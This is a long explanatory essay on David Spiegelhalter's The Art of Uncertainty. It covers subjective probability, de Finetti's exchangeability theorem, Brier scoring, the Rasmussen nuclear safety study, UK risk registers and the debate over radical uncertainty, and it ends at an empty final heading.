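# David Spiegelhalter's The Art of Uncertainty on probability, deep uncertainty and catastrophic risk

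## What does Spiegelhalter mean by saying that probability does not exist?

*The Art of Uncertainty* (2024) is a book for general readers by the British statistician David Spiegelhalter, about how people should think and calculate when they do not know something. Spiegelhalter worked for Britain's Medical Research Council for thirty-two years. In the 1980s he helped develop methods for handling probability in expert systems, the AI programs of that period. He was later Winton Professor of the Public Understanding of Risk at Cambridge, where he is now an emeritus professor of statistics.

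*The Art of Uncertainty* treats uncertainty as a relationship between a person and the outside world, whether the subject is dice, medical statistics, disasters or situations that nobody understands well enough to model. A probability puts a number on that uncertainty, so it too belongs to the person. Clegg (2024), reviewing the book, quotes its thesis that "all probabilities are judgements expressing personal uncertainty" and warns that some mathematicians would find it controversial.

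The slogan "probability does not exist" comes from the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti, who put it at the front of his *Theory of Probability*. Spiegelhalter came across it as a student in the 1970s, when his mentor Adrian Smith was translating the book into English, and says it has profoundly influenced his thinking ever since.

### The covered coin

Spiegelhalter asks an audience for the probability that a coin he is about to flip will land heads, and people say a half. He flips the coin, covers it, looks at it himself, and then asks for *their* probability that it is heads. After some hesitation, most grudgingly repeat "half". Nothing random remains by then. Spiegelhalter has seen the coin, so his own probability is 1 if it shows heads and 0 if it doesn't. The audience's probability is still one half, and neither he nor they have made a mistake.

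Spiegelhalter defines uncertainty as "the conscious awareness of ignorance". It needs a subject, the person or group who is uncertain, and an object, the thing they are uncertain about. The object must be something people could check, at least in principle, so the book excludes questions such as whether God exists or which Beatles song is best. Two people can reasonably assign different probabilities to the same object because they know different things.

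The flip also separates two kinds of uncertainty. Before it, the audience has aleatory uncertainty, about what they cannot yet know, and afterwards they have epistemic uncertainty, about a settled outcome they do not know. People use the same number for both, and a subjectivist accepts this. De Finetti (1989), in *Probabilism*, the English translation of a 1931 essay, quotes the French mathematician Émile Borel's point that one can bet on a coin after it has landed, provided one has not seen it. A strict frequentist, who takes probability to be a long-run proportion, would say that the landed coin is either heads or tails and that no probability of one half applies to it.

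Private knowledge of this kind can be worth money. In 2012 the poker player Phil Ivey won £7.7 million at a London casino by getting the staff to turn certain cards round, so that he could recognise them later from tiny irregularities on their backs. The order of the cards was as random as before, but Ivey was a little less uncertain than the casino about the next card. The UK Supreme Court reckoned that this turned a house advantage of over 1% into an advantage to him of over 6%. It also ruled that he had cheated, so he never got the money. Spiegelhalter sometimes makes the same point by using a two-headed coin, so that his audience's first, confident answer of "half" depends on trusting him.

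### From a rain forecast to a drug trial

Spiegelhalter made this argument in a December 2024 essay for *Nature*, which Scientific American reprinted as *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*. He begins with a forecaster who can check tomorrow's predicted temperature against a thermometer, but has no true value to compare with a predicted 70% chance of rain. It either rains or stays dry, and there is no "probability-ometer" to show that the real figure was 64%.

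Philosophers and statisticians have tried to define probability as something that could be measured. On the frequency account, it is the proportion of times an event would happen in infinitely many repetitions of essentially the same situation. Nobody can repeat a clinical trial infinitely many times, let alone a particular day. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested treating a set of data as a sample from a hypothetical infinite population, which Spiegelhalter regards as a thought experiment. Others describe probabilities as propensities, meaning real tendencies in things, such as a man's tendency to have a heart attack within ten years. Spiegelhalter objects that nobody could verify such a tendency.

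De Finetti had a sharper argument against defining probability as frequency. Over many trials, the frequency of an event will *probably* lie close to its probability. More trials make a close match more probable but never guarantee it. The definition is therefore circular, because it relies on the idea of "probably" that it is meant to explain.

The essay's main scientific example is the RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments on people in British hospitals with COVID-19. In one part of it, researchers allocated more than 6,000 patients at random to ordinary care or to ordinary care plus dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. Among patients on ventilators the steroid cut the daily risk of death, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 49% for the reduction and a P value of 0.0001. (The P value is the calculated probability of so extreme a result if the drug did nothing. Spiegelhalter gives the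 reduction itself as 29%, which must be a slip, since both the interval and the P value fit a figure of about 36%.)

The analysts had to assume, to get those numbers, that patients' outcomes were independent of one another, though patients in the same hospital in the same month share staff and changing routines. They also had to assume, falsely, that everyone in a group had the same underlying chance of surviving 28 days. Spiegelhalter's point is that the 0.0001 depends on such assumptions and is not an objective fact about the drug. He does not think this undermines the result. The effect was so large that a more realistic model would barely change the conclusion, and the finding saved hundreds of thousands of lives. With a marginal effect, he would want the analysts to check whether the conclusion held under other assumptions.

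Spiegelhalter allows two exceptions. Subatomic events may have fixed probabilities of their own, though on at least one interpretation of quantum mechanics even those express a relation to an observer. Some other processes are so complicated that they behave predictably in the long run even if strict laws govern every step, such as dice, roulette wheels, shuffled cards, lottery balls, random-number generators, the motion of gas molecules and the inheritance of genes. For these processes he is willing to say "the" probability, which he calls pseudo-objective. Everywhere else, including sport, economics, climate and catastrophe models, he thinks it makes no sense to treat a judgement as an estimate of a true probability.

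### Why personal numbers should obey the laws of probability

If people make up their own probabilities, why should those numbers obey the laws of probability? The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey gave one of the first answers in 1926, based on the choices people make. Suppose a woman will receive a prize worth 10 to her if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't, and she would be equally happy with something worth 7 for certain. She is giving the prize a weight of 0.7, and that weight is her probability of rain. Ramsey showed that all the laws of probability follow from preferences of this sort among gambles.

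A bettor who breaks the laws of probability can lose money whatever happens. Someone who pays 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry, spends £1.20 and is certain to get back only £1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and de Finetti made it famous. Many philosophers object that the argument gives a practical reason to be consistent but no reason to think that consistent beliefs are better as beliefs, as Berkovitz recounts in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*. Berkovitz thinks the objection misreads de Finetti. A newer derivation of the laws replaces bets with scoring rules, which are formulas that reward or penalise a stated probability once the outcome is known.

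The laws of probability allow even strange beliefs, provided they are consistent. De Finetti imagined a numerologist who gives the number 7 a probability of 9/10 of coming up in a lottery draw and the number 39 a probability of 8/10. To be consistent, he must give at least 7/10 to both coming up, because 9/10 + 8/10 − 1 = 7/10. If he does, the logic of probability provides no further grounds for objection. De Finetti was willing to call this man crazy but not wrong, and he held that no experience could ever prove a probability right or wrong.

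Spiegelhalter is less permissive. He writes that if he claimed to be 99.9% certain that he could fly off his roof, he would turn out to be a poor judge of probability. His favourite definition comes from a particular reading of a wartime paper by Alan Turing. On this reading, if you give rain tomorrow a 70% probability, you are treating tomorrow as one of all the occasions on which you say 70%, and you expect rain on 70% of them. The probability is still a personal judgement, but a long enough record of such judgements can show that the person making them judges badly.

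### Exchangeability and acting "as if"

De Finetti denied that objective chances exist, but he also explained why people who talk about them so often get sensible answers. His explanation depends on exchangeability. You treat a series of observations as exchangeable if rearranging them does not change the probability you give the series. De Finetti's own example is six tosses of a coin that might not be fair. Two heads and four tails can come in 15 orders, and someone who judges the tosses exchangeable gives all 15 the same probability, without having to believe that the coin has some hidden chance of landing heads.

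De Finetti proved that, if such a series could go on without end, the probability of any particular run of *n* tosses containing *k* heads must take this form:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ)

Here θ is a number between 0 and 1, and F is a probability distribution over its possible values. If the tosses were independent and each had a chance θ of landing heads, the run would have probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The integral averages this probability over θ, weighted by F. So someone who starts only with the judgement that the order of heads and tails doesn't affect a run's probability assigns the same probabilities as someone who believes in a fixed chance and is unsure what it is.

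Suppose F is flat, so that every value of θ counts equally. Any one order of two heads and four tails then has probability 1/105, and the 15 orders together have probability 1/7. Having seen such a run, this person should give 3/8 to heads on the next toss. Now take a second person who begins by leaning towards heads, with an F that averages 0.8 (a Beta(8, 2) distribution, in the standard notation). Their probabilities for heads on the next toss move as follows:

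| Heads seen so far | Flat start | Start leaning towards heads |
|---|---|---|
| No tosses yet | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 2 in 6 tosses | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 200 in 600 tosses | 0.334 | 0.341 |

They began far apart, and 600 tosses have brought them within a hundredth of each other, although neither has discovered an objective chance in the coin. De Finetti himself noted that enough data swamps the opinion you began with, unless that opinion was extreme. Spiegelhalter finds the theorem remarkable because it leads from a purely subjective judgement to the conclusion that "we should act as if events were driven by objective chances".

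The condition "without end" matters because the result can fail for a finite sequence. Suppose exactly one of two finalists must win, and you think them evenly matched. Swapping them doesn't change your probabilities, so your judgement is exchangeable. But no mixture of equal, independent chances can reproduce it, because such chances would sometimes let both finalists win, or neither.

The formula also has an implication for a single unprecedented event, though Spiegelhalter does not draw it in the essay. When *n* = 1, the integral reduces to the average value of θ under F. For the two people above, that is 0.5 and 0.8, the probabilities they started with, so assuming an underlying chance adds nothing. With no second toss to bring their views closer, they could disagree for ever without either being inconsistent.

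Grouping the event with others to supply the missing series also takes judgement. Spiegelhalter's introduction mentions the possibility of a catastrophic global war in the next hundred years, which a forecaster might group with the wars of earlier centuries. De Finetti's example was the death of a 40-year-old Italian lawyer, which can be grouped with the deaths of lawyers, of Italians or of people in general. He saw nothing in the facts that makes one of these classes the right one.

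De Finetti still gave probabilities to single events, and Spiegelhalter, as Bright (2025) reports in a review of *The Art of Uncertainty*, rejects the view of the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight that some futures admit no probability at all. But two people can give the same probability on very different evidence. De Finetti compared an urn that you know is half white balls with one that is either one-third or two-thirds white, when you can't tell which. Your probability of drawing white is one half for both. A few draws would change that probability for the unknown urn but not for the known one, a difference de Finetti called stability. The probability of an unprecedented event may be as unstable as the one for the unknown urn, with no repeated trials to refine it.

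### Costa, Gelman and the word "exist"

Spiegelhalter ends the essay by saying that "in our everyday world, probability probably does not exist", but that people often do well to act as if it did. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, agrees with nearly everything before that line but objects to the line itself. Costa argues that "as if" makes probability a convenient fiction, whereas de Finetti saw it as the logic of coherent belief, whose rules people must follow to avoid contradicting themselves.

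Costa is right about what de Finetti's slogan meant. In the 1974 preface, which Wagenmakers transcribes in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, de Finetti puts probability alongside phlogiston, the cosmic ether and witches only if people regard it as having "some kind of objective existence". But Spiegelhalter reads him the same way, and his essay fairly answers the rest of Costa's objection. Spiegelhalter's "as if" comes straight after the exchangeability theorem and means that it is useful to pretend θ exists. He has already drawn on Ramsey to support the laws of probability, without any pretending. Costa also omits "in our everyday world" and "often" when quoting Spiegelhalter's aphorism, which makes it sound more sweeping than it is. Still, Spiegelhalter wrote "probability" where his argument supports only "objective chance", and someone who reads the aphorism on its own will probably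 take it as Costa did.

De Finetti also allowed for useful fictions. In *Probabilism* he discusses the habit of treating a coin as fair until the results give reason to doubt it. He thought this strictly meaningless, but accepted it as an approximation when people reason "as if" it made sense. Berkovitz goes further and believes that de Finetti was always an instrumentalist, someone who values probabilities as tools. Berkovitz's version of instrumentalism requires rigorous reasoning from all the available evidence, but it still blurs the contrast Costa relies on.

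In *Why probability probably doesn't exist*, the Columbia University statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) responds to the essay by agreeing that probability does not exist, in the sense that straight lines, angles and real numbers do not exist either. All of them belong to mathematical models. The angles of a triangle drawn on the ground, for example, do not add up to exactly 180 degrees, because the Earth is not flat. Gelman asks, in effect, why probability should be singled out. One commenter on his post replied that Spiegelhalter had not singled it out.

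All applied mathematics rests on assumptions and judgement, so Gelman would be right if that were the only charge against probability. De Finetti had already conceded much of this when he compared a precise probability to a precise weight, since both are useful idealisations of something blurred. But a surveyor can measure the angle on the ground and find out how far the model is off, whereas nobody can do that with the 70% in Spiegelhalter's rain forecast. A long-run frequency can stand in for the missing measurement only in the casino-like cases that he has already set aside.

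Another commenter challenged the covered-coin example. If one of three apples is hidden under a bowl, a visitor will count two while you count three, yet nobody concludes that counting is subjective. This is a good challenge, but the coin example survives it. The visitor is wrong about the number of apples, and lifting the bowl will correct the mistake. Someone who says "half" about the covered coin isn't wrong about any fact, and when Spiegelhalter lifts his hand they will see heads or tails rather than a more accurate probability.

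## How can a personal probability be tested, and what happens when the event is a rare catastrophe?

Nobody can observe the correct probability of rain, but Spiegelhalter still wants people to put numbers on their uncertainty, because vague words can do harm. His example in *The Art of Uncertainty* is the American plan to overthrow Fidel Castro in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave an invasion by Cuban exiles about a 30% chance of success. Brigadier General David Gray, who drafted the report for President Kennedy, wrote this as "a fair chance", by which he meant "not too good". Kennedy apparently thought it meant reasonable odds, and he approved the plan. About 1,500 exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs that April, and Castro's forces killed over a hundred and captured most of the others.

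Spiegelhalter acknowledges in *Make Smarter Decisions in an Unpredictable World* that Kennedy had other reasons for his decision besides the wording. The 30% may also have been too high. General Taylor, who led the later inquiry, thought someone should have told Kennedy that the chances of success were about one in ten.

Other words are just as ambiguous. When researchers asked 5,000 people in 25 countries what probability "likely" conveys, the median answer was 60%, but one answer in ten fell outside the range from 25% to 90%. Some organisations therefore define such words numerically. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" to mean 66% to 100%, which excludes the survey's median answer. British intelligence uses it to mean 55% to 75%. Its analysts would have to describe the Bay of Pigs estimate as "unlikely".

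These scales are least helpful for catastrophes. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* uses a version of the intelligence scale in which "remote chance" covers everything from 0 to 5%, so risks of 1 in 20 and 1 in a million get the same phrase.

### Scoring a guess

A personal probability can also be scored. *The Art of Uncertainty* includes a quiz that does this, and *Communicating uncertainty about the future, the present and the past* (Spiegelhalter, 2025) describes a version he tried on an audience at the Bank of England. One question was whether the Bank of England or Sweden's Riksbank is older (the Riksbank is, by 26 years). You choose an answer and state your confidence in it, from 5 for a pure guess to 10 for certainty. The last row below shows the average score that someone who is really 70% sure should expect.

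| Stated confidence | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if right | 0 | 9 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 25 |
| Score if wrong | 0 | −11 | −24 | −39 | −56 | −75 |
| Expected score if 70% sure | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −5 |

If you are 70% sure, saying 7 gives an average score of 0.7 × 16 − 0.3 × 24 = 4, and every other answer does worse. Honest answers also score best at every other level of confidence, because saying *c* when your real confidence is *q* on this scale loses (*c* − *q*)² points on average compared with saying *q*. Claiming certainty when you are 70% sure therefore loses 3² = 9 points, which lowers your average score from 4 to −5.

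The lopsided penalties encourage people to state their true confidence. Suppose the quiz instead gave 1 point for a right answer at confidence 6, rising to 5 points at confidence 10, and took away the same amounts for wrong answers. Someone who was 70% sure would then score highest on average by saying 10.

Subtracting each score from 25 gives a penalty equal to 100 times the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If you say 7 and are right, the penalty is 100 × (1 − 0.7)² = 9. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed this squared error in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. Its average over many forecasts is called the Brier score, and a lower score is better.

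The Brier score rewards calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, but it also rewards distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster says 80% on a third of the days and 5% on the others, and it rains on 80% and 5% of those days respectively. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her score is better, at about 0.085, because she can tell which days are more likely to be wet.

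Forecasting tournaments use the same penalty to identify superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Spiegelhalter says they draw on many sources of information, know their own biases and readily change their minds. In an interview about *The Art of Uncertainty*, he says skilled forecasters can distinguish a 73% chance from a 75% one.

Only a huge number of forecasts can provide evidence for a distinction that fine. If events of a certain kind happen 73% of the time, always forecasting 75% gives an average Brier score only 0.0004 worse than always forecasting 73%. It would take about 8,000 independent questions to distinguish that gap clearly from luck. Tournament organisers can pool many people's answers to questions that will be resolved soon, but nobody can do this with catastrophes.

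### Ten per cent or one per cent

Suppose one person gives a disaster a 10% probability and another gives it 1%. If the disaster happens, the evidence favours the first person by 10 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by only 1.1 to 1 (0.99/0.90), and someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should now lean towards the second by 52% to 48%.

Twenty independent cases without a disaster raise the ratio to 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, which is useful evidence but far from conclusive. Testing smaller probabilities takes impractically many cases. It would take about 2,100 uneventful ones to favour 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 1,000 by the same ratio. Successive years of one arms race or one climate are also not independent cases, and nobody would be left to score the probabilities after human extinction.

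### The Rasmussen report

Because disasters are rare, engineers have tried to estimate their probability by studying the smaller failures that would have to combine to cause one. The most famous attempt is the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published after three years' work by a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. American commercial reactors had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. That record was weak evidence about the meltdown rate, since it was only 1.09 times as probable if the rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year as if the rate was ten times higher.

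Rasmussen's team began with an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and drew an event tree showing what would follow if each safety system worked or failed. For each system they drew a fault tree, which traced its failure back to pumps, valves and human errors. They had data on many of these parts even where no whole system had ever failed. Combining the probabilities gave an estimate of 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year of a melt among the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980.

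Most meltdowns, they thought, would kill nobody quickly. To find out how bad the worst ones could be, they worked through 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population. They plotted the results as F-N curves, which show the frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. *The Art of Uncertainty* reproduces these curves. Some of the annual chances behind them are:

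| Early deaths | 100 reactors | Hurricanes | Plane crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 2,000 |

The executive summary compared the reactor figures to the chance of a meteor hitting an American city, and put the uncertainty in the probabilities at a factor of five either way. The true annual chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths would then lie between 1 in 5 million and 1 in 200,000.

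The curves covered only deaths soon after an accident. Elsewhere the summary considered an accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor-year. By the study's figures, this accident would cause fewer than ten early deaths. It would also cause about 170 cancers a year, mostly over the next few decades.

Critics attacked the study so strongly that the NRC set up a review under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method and called the study a conscientious and honest effort. They could not tell whether its probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the study understated the uncertainty, but couldn't say by how much.

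One reason was common-cause failure. If two pumps each fail once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if one failure in ten comes from something that disables both, such as a fire or the loss of a shared power supply, they fail together about once in 1,000 demands. Rasmussen's team had too little data to say how often this would happen. The team also didn't account for operators who improvise their way out of trouble, which pushed the estimate up. The reviewers added that nobody can prove an event tree is complete.

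In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, an interviewer asked Lewis whether the findings might be right with no way of measuring whether they were. He replied, "That's exactly right." The industry's defence, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the contractor Science Applications, argued that Rasmussen's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, but even it conceded that his error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

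In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and stopped treating the overall risk estimate as reliable, in a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The commission still wanted its staff to use the method more, especially to compare designs and find weak points. It also told them to point out how hard it is to be highly confident in estimates "well below the values set by experience".

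Two months later a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a small loss of coolant and mistakes by the operators. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), by the NRC historian Tom Wellock, recounts that Rasmussen's team had identified both as important contributors to the risk. The accident revived the method's reputation, but it was evidence against the team's headline estimate of a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor-year. American plants had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. At 1 in 20,000, the chance of any core melt in that time was about 2%, while at 1 in 2,000 it was about 18%. If a partial meltdown counts, this one accident favoured the higher rate by about nine to one, whereas 200 reactor-years without a meltdown had favoured the lower rate by only 1.09 to one. This doesn't prove that 1 in 20,000 was wrong, since events with a 2% chance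 sometimes happen.

### The worst plausible case

Governments have to compare disasters for which nobody could draw an F-N curve. The UK's 2023 register covers 89 risks, and officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each one, which is the worst plausible version after discounting highly unlikely variations. They then estimate the chance that the scenario will occur at least once in the next five years, or the next two for malicious acts such as hostage-taking. For malicious acts, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. They place each estimate in one of five bands: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%.

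The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* reviewed the method used in the classified 2019 assessment, a predecessor of the assessment behind the 2023 register. The academy found likelihood especially hard to quantify for malicious threats and events that have never happened, and warned that a single scenario can hide the cumulative risk of many variations. Suppose a disaster could take five independent forms, each with a 2% chance. Each form falls in the 1–5% band, but the chance of at least one occurring is 9.6%, which falls in the next band up.

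The academy recommended using several scenarios for each risk and giving less attention to likelihood. As a more radical alternative, it proposed plotting impact against how well prepared the country is. That is a sensible response to the testing problem, because an exercise can show whether hospitals have enough beds, but only a long run of disasters can show whether 0.2% was right. However, preparation costs money, and a government that ignored likelihood altogether would have no reason to prepare for floods before meteors. The academy accepts that likelihood still matters for frequent hazards and for capabilities that take a long time to build.

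The government adopted many of the recommendations, including extra scenarios where the impacts would differ substantially, but it kept likelihood on the chart, where it remains in the latest edition, from July 2026. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a catastrophic pandemic a 5–25% chance over five years, in a scenario that assumes up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. Even this forecast would be hard to score, because if a pandemic made 30% of people ill, officials would have to decide whether their scenario had occurred.

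### How fast the tail falls

By discounting the most unlikely variations, the register removes the far end of the range, where an F-N curve would show the greatest losses. How much this matters depends on how quickly the probability falls as the loss grows. A simple model is the Pareto tail. If a country's economy has already lost more than 1% of its output, the chance that the loss exceeds *x*% is

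P(loss > *x*% | loss > 1%) = (1/*x*)ᵃ

where *a* is the shape of the tail. In *The Art of Uncertainty* Spiegelhalter plots curves from a more general version of this family, with shapes 1, 2 and 3, for the fall in GDP at the start of 2020. In the simple version the chances are:

| Loss exceeds | Shape 1 | Shape 2 | Shape 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

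The three columns differ by a factor of four at a loss of 2% and by a factor of 100 at a loss of 10%. With shape 1, losses between 10% and 100% contribute as much to the average loss as losses between 1% and 10%, whereas with shape 3 they contribute a hundredth as much as those smaller losses.

Rasmussen's figures show the same variety. For plane crashes, the annual chance of at least 1,000 deaths is a thousandth of the chance of at least 100, as it would be for a Pareto tail with shape 3. For reactors it is a tenth, as with shape 1, and for hurricanes it is a fifth. The chance falls more slowly for hurricanes than for plane crashes because a hurricane can hit a whole coast, while a plane crash can kill only a limited number of people.

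An analyst usually has to estimate the shape from moderate losses and then extend the curve to severe ones. Suppose she has 20 losses above 1% and estimates a shape of 2 from them. The 95% confidence interval for the shape runs from about 1.1 to 2.9, so the chance of a loss above 10%, given one above 1%, could be from roughly 8% to 0.1%. Even that range is valid only if severe losses follow the same curve as moderate ones, and losses from a war or a financial collapse might not.

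### Several teams and a rating of confidence

Spiegelhalter's first remedy for doubtful models is to use several of them. During the pandemic, eight British teams ran 12 models to estimate R, the average number of people whom each infected person went on to infect. Their uncertainty intervals often didn't overlap, so the intervals couldn't all be right. Each was too narrow because it covered the uncertainty within a model but not the possibility that the model was wrong. The teams met every week, agreed on a combined estimate with a wider interval, and published it alongside the 12 separate estimates.

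If one team puts R between 0.8 and 0.9 and another puts it between 1.0 and 1.1, they disagree about whether the epidemic is shrinking or growing. Someone who saw only the first estimate would not know this was in doubt.

Spiegelhalter makes a similar point about the 2011 search for Osama bin Laden. Some of President Obama's advisers thought there was only a 30–40% chance that bin Laden was in the compound at Abbottabad, and others put it as high as 80–90%. Obama called it "basically 50–50" and approved the raid. Spiegelhalter thinks Obama benefited from hearing the range of views. If the advisers had settled on a single figure beforehand, Obama would not have known how far apart they were.

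Using several teams protects against assumptions that only one team makes, but does little about those they all share. If none of Rasmussen's critics had thought of common-cause failures, ten more teams drawing fault trees might have produced similar numbers.

His second remedy is to rate the quality of the analysis separately from its result. Spiegelhalter worked on the statistics for Britain's inquiry into infected blood, which covered treatment given between 1970 and 1991. The expert group estimated how many people had caught each virus and rated its confidence in each estimate: high for HIV, medium for hepatitis C and low for hepatitis B. The hepatitis C figures also had 95% uncertainty intervals, but these show only the uncertainty implied by the model, while the rating shows how far the group trusted the model and its data. Intelligence agencies, the IPCC, medical reviewers and the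 British risk register use similar scales. The UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that the lines on either side of each dot on the register's charts represent the uncertainty in the assessment.

A rating like this would have suited the Rasmussen report better than its factor of five. It conveys something close to de Finetti's idea of stability, or how easily new evidence would shift a probability. However, the quiz cannot score "low confidence". The nearest test would be whether estimates with low ratings move further than the others as new evidence arrives, but for a disaster that has never happened there may be little new evidence.

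## What does the book advise when the possible outcomes cannot be listed?

A low-confidence rating has to accompany an estimate, and sometimes nobody is willing to give an estimate. Chapter 13 of *The Art of Uncertainty* covers deep uncertainty, which Spiegelhalter defines as a situation we don't understand well, in which we are unwilling to assign probabilities and have little confidence in any model. The events may never have happened before, and we may be unable to imagine what shocks are coming.

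In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, popularised the term "unknown unknowns" for such shocks, "the ones we don't know we don't know". In the introduction to *The Art of Uncertainty*, Spiegelhalter extends the term to delusions, things people mistakenly think they know, such as an inappropriate assumption that nobody has questioned or a confident but inadequate list of what could happen. He wants readers to be humble enough to turn unknown unknowns into known ones, or at least acknowledged ones.

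In 2010, ash from an Icelandic volcano closed much of Europe's airspace for days. Spiegelhalter sat on the committee that British officials hastily set up, and he recalls in an interview about *The Art of Uncertainty* that nobody had a plan. Reopening the airspace depended on whether manufacturers would let their planes fly through thin ash. Somebody had thought of an eruption like this, but it was not on the national risk register. An event can therefore be an unknown unknown to a government even if a volcanologist is familiar with it. This fits the view that uncertainty is a relation between a person and the world.

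### Keynes, Knight and the incalculable

Economists have argued about such events for a century, as John Kay recounts in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). In 1921 Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line in 1937. He did not count roulette as uncertain, and thought the weather only moderately so. But he saw no scientific basis for "any calculable probability whatever" when it came to the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time or the social position of wealthy people in 1970.

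Spiegelhalter believes that subjective probability made Keynes's and Knight's views out of date. Keynes says that nobody can calculate such a probability. Spiegelhalter replies that this "does not mean there is no way of assessing probability". Knight likewise considers only measurable probabilities and ignores those based on judgement. Spiegelhalter also dislikes the modern term "Knightian uncertainty", which economists use when people "don't know the probability distribution", because it implies that a true distribution exists and we happen not to know it.

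This reply works better against Knight, who wrote five years before Ramsey's paper, than against Keynes, who was Ramsey's colleague at Cambridge. By Kay's account, Keynes briefly accepted Ramsey's argument and then went back to his earlier position. He was rejecting subjective probability in 1937, so he must already have known about it. Still, Spiegelhalter's distinction between calculating and assessing answers what Keynes wrote, because a forecaster in 1937 could have put odds on a European war without claiming to have calculated them.

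Spiegelhalter prefers to think of a continuum. Games of chance, which need only a little judgement, are at one end, and "the shambles down in the corner", where nobody can list the outcomes, is at the other. He therefore agrees with Keynes that probability can't be used for some questions, but thinks there are fewer such questions than Keynes did.

### The case for radical uncertainty

Kay and Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England from 2003 to 2013, defended the older view in a 2020 book, also called *Radical Uncertainty*. They call uncertainty resolvable if you can look up the answer or use a known probability distribution, and radical if you can do neither. Radical uncertainty includes events that nobody could have imagined, but Kay and King are mostly concerned with the wide range of cases between those events and ones with known probabilities, such as a long losing streak at roulette.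 In these cases, people can speculate about the future but will never agree on it.

Their best example is a warning, published just as it came true, that people must expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. Kay thinks it makes no sense to ask, before or after the event, for the probability that such an epidemic would break out in Wuhan in December 2019. A health ministry could have prepared for a new virus without knowing that probability.

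Kay also attacks the betting argument for subjective probability. A Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, works only against people who accept the bets, and sensible people refuse most bets because whoever is offering them probably knows more than they do. This is a good objection. Suppose you would pay up to 30p for a ticket worth £1 if some event happens, and would sell such a ticket only for 80p or more. Nobody can use those prices to guarantee you a loss, yet they don't commit you to any one probability between 30% and 80%. So the betting argument does not show that a rational person must have an exact probability for everything.

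Forecasting tournaments don't settle the matter either. In his 2016 newspaper column *Radical uncertainty*, Kay complains that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies superforecasters, replaces interesting questions with ones he can score. For example, "How will the Syrian war develop?" becomes a question about how many Syrian refugees will land in Europe in 2016. Kay also argues that nobody in 1976 could have given a sensible probability for the smartphone, because they wouldn't have understood a description of one. But he accepts that people might approach copper prices and interest rates probabilistically. He therefore concedes two of Keynes's examples but keeps the open-ended ones, such as what society will be like in fifty years.

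Finally, made-up numbers can do damage. During the credit crunch, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. On the usual bell curve, even a seven-standard-deviation day should happen only once in about three billion years, so the model was wrong. King's *Radical Uncertainty*, a summary of his book with Kay, says that banks had let their safety margins run down, and blames the pretence of knowing an unknowable future for hindering resilience. He and Kay advise people to begin by asking "What is going on here?", then form a "reference narrative", a realistic story of how things ought to go, and check that their plans would survive events that might derail it.

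The science writer Tom Chivers (2020), in *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty*, agrees with Kay and King about the bad models but not about giving up numbers. He points out that forecasters can leave room for the unexpected. For Bolivia's 2020 presidential election, Tetlock's project gave Luis Arce 31%, three other candidates 27%, 23% and 16%, and "someone else or another outcome" 3%. Arce won, after the pandemic had delayed the vote by months. Kay and King recommend answering "I don't know" when asked how likely another global financial crisis is within ten years. Chivers would count perhaps two in the past century, start from 20% and adjust.

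Chivers is right about elections and probably about financial crises, which people can define and count. But the 3% for Bolivia was useful because the named candidates covered nearly everything that could happen. In a forecast of society fifty years from now, "something else" might need most of the probability, and a planner would learn very little from that.

### Was the president better off with the numbers?

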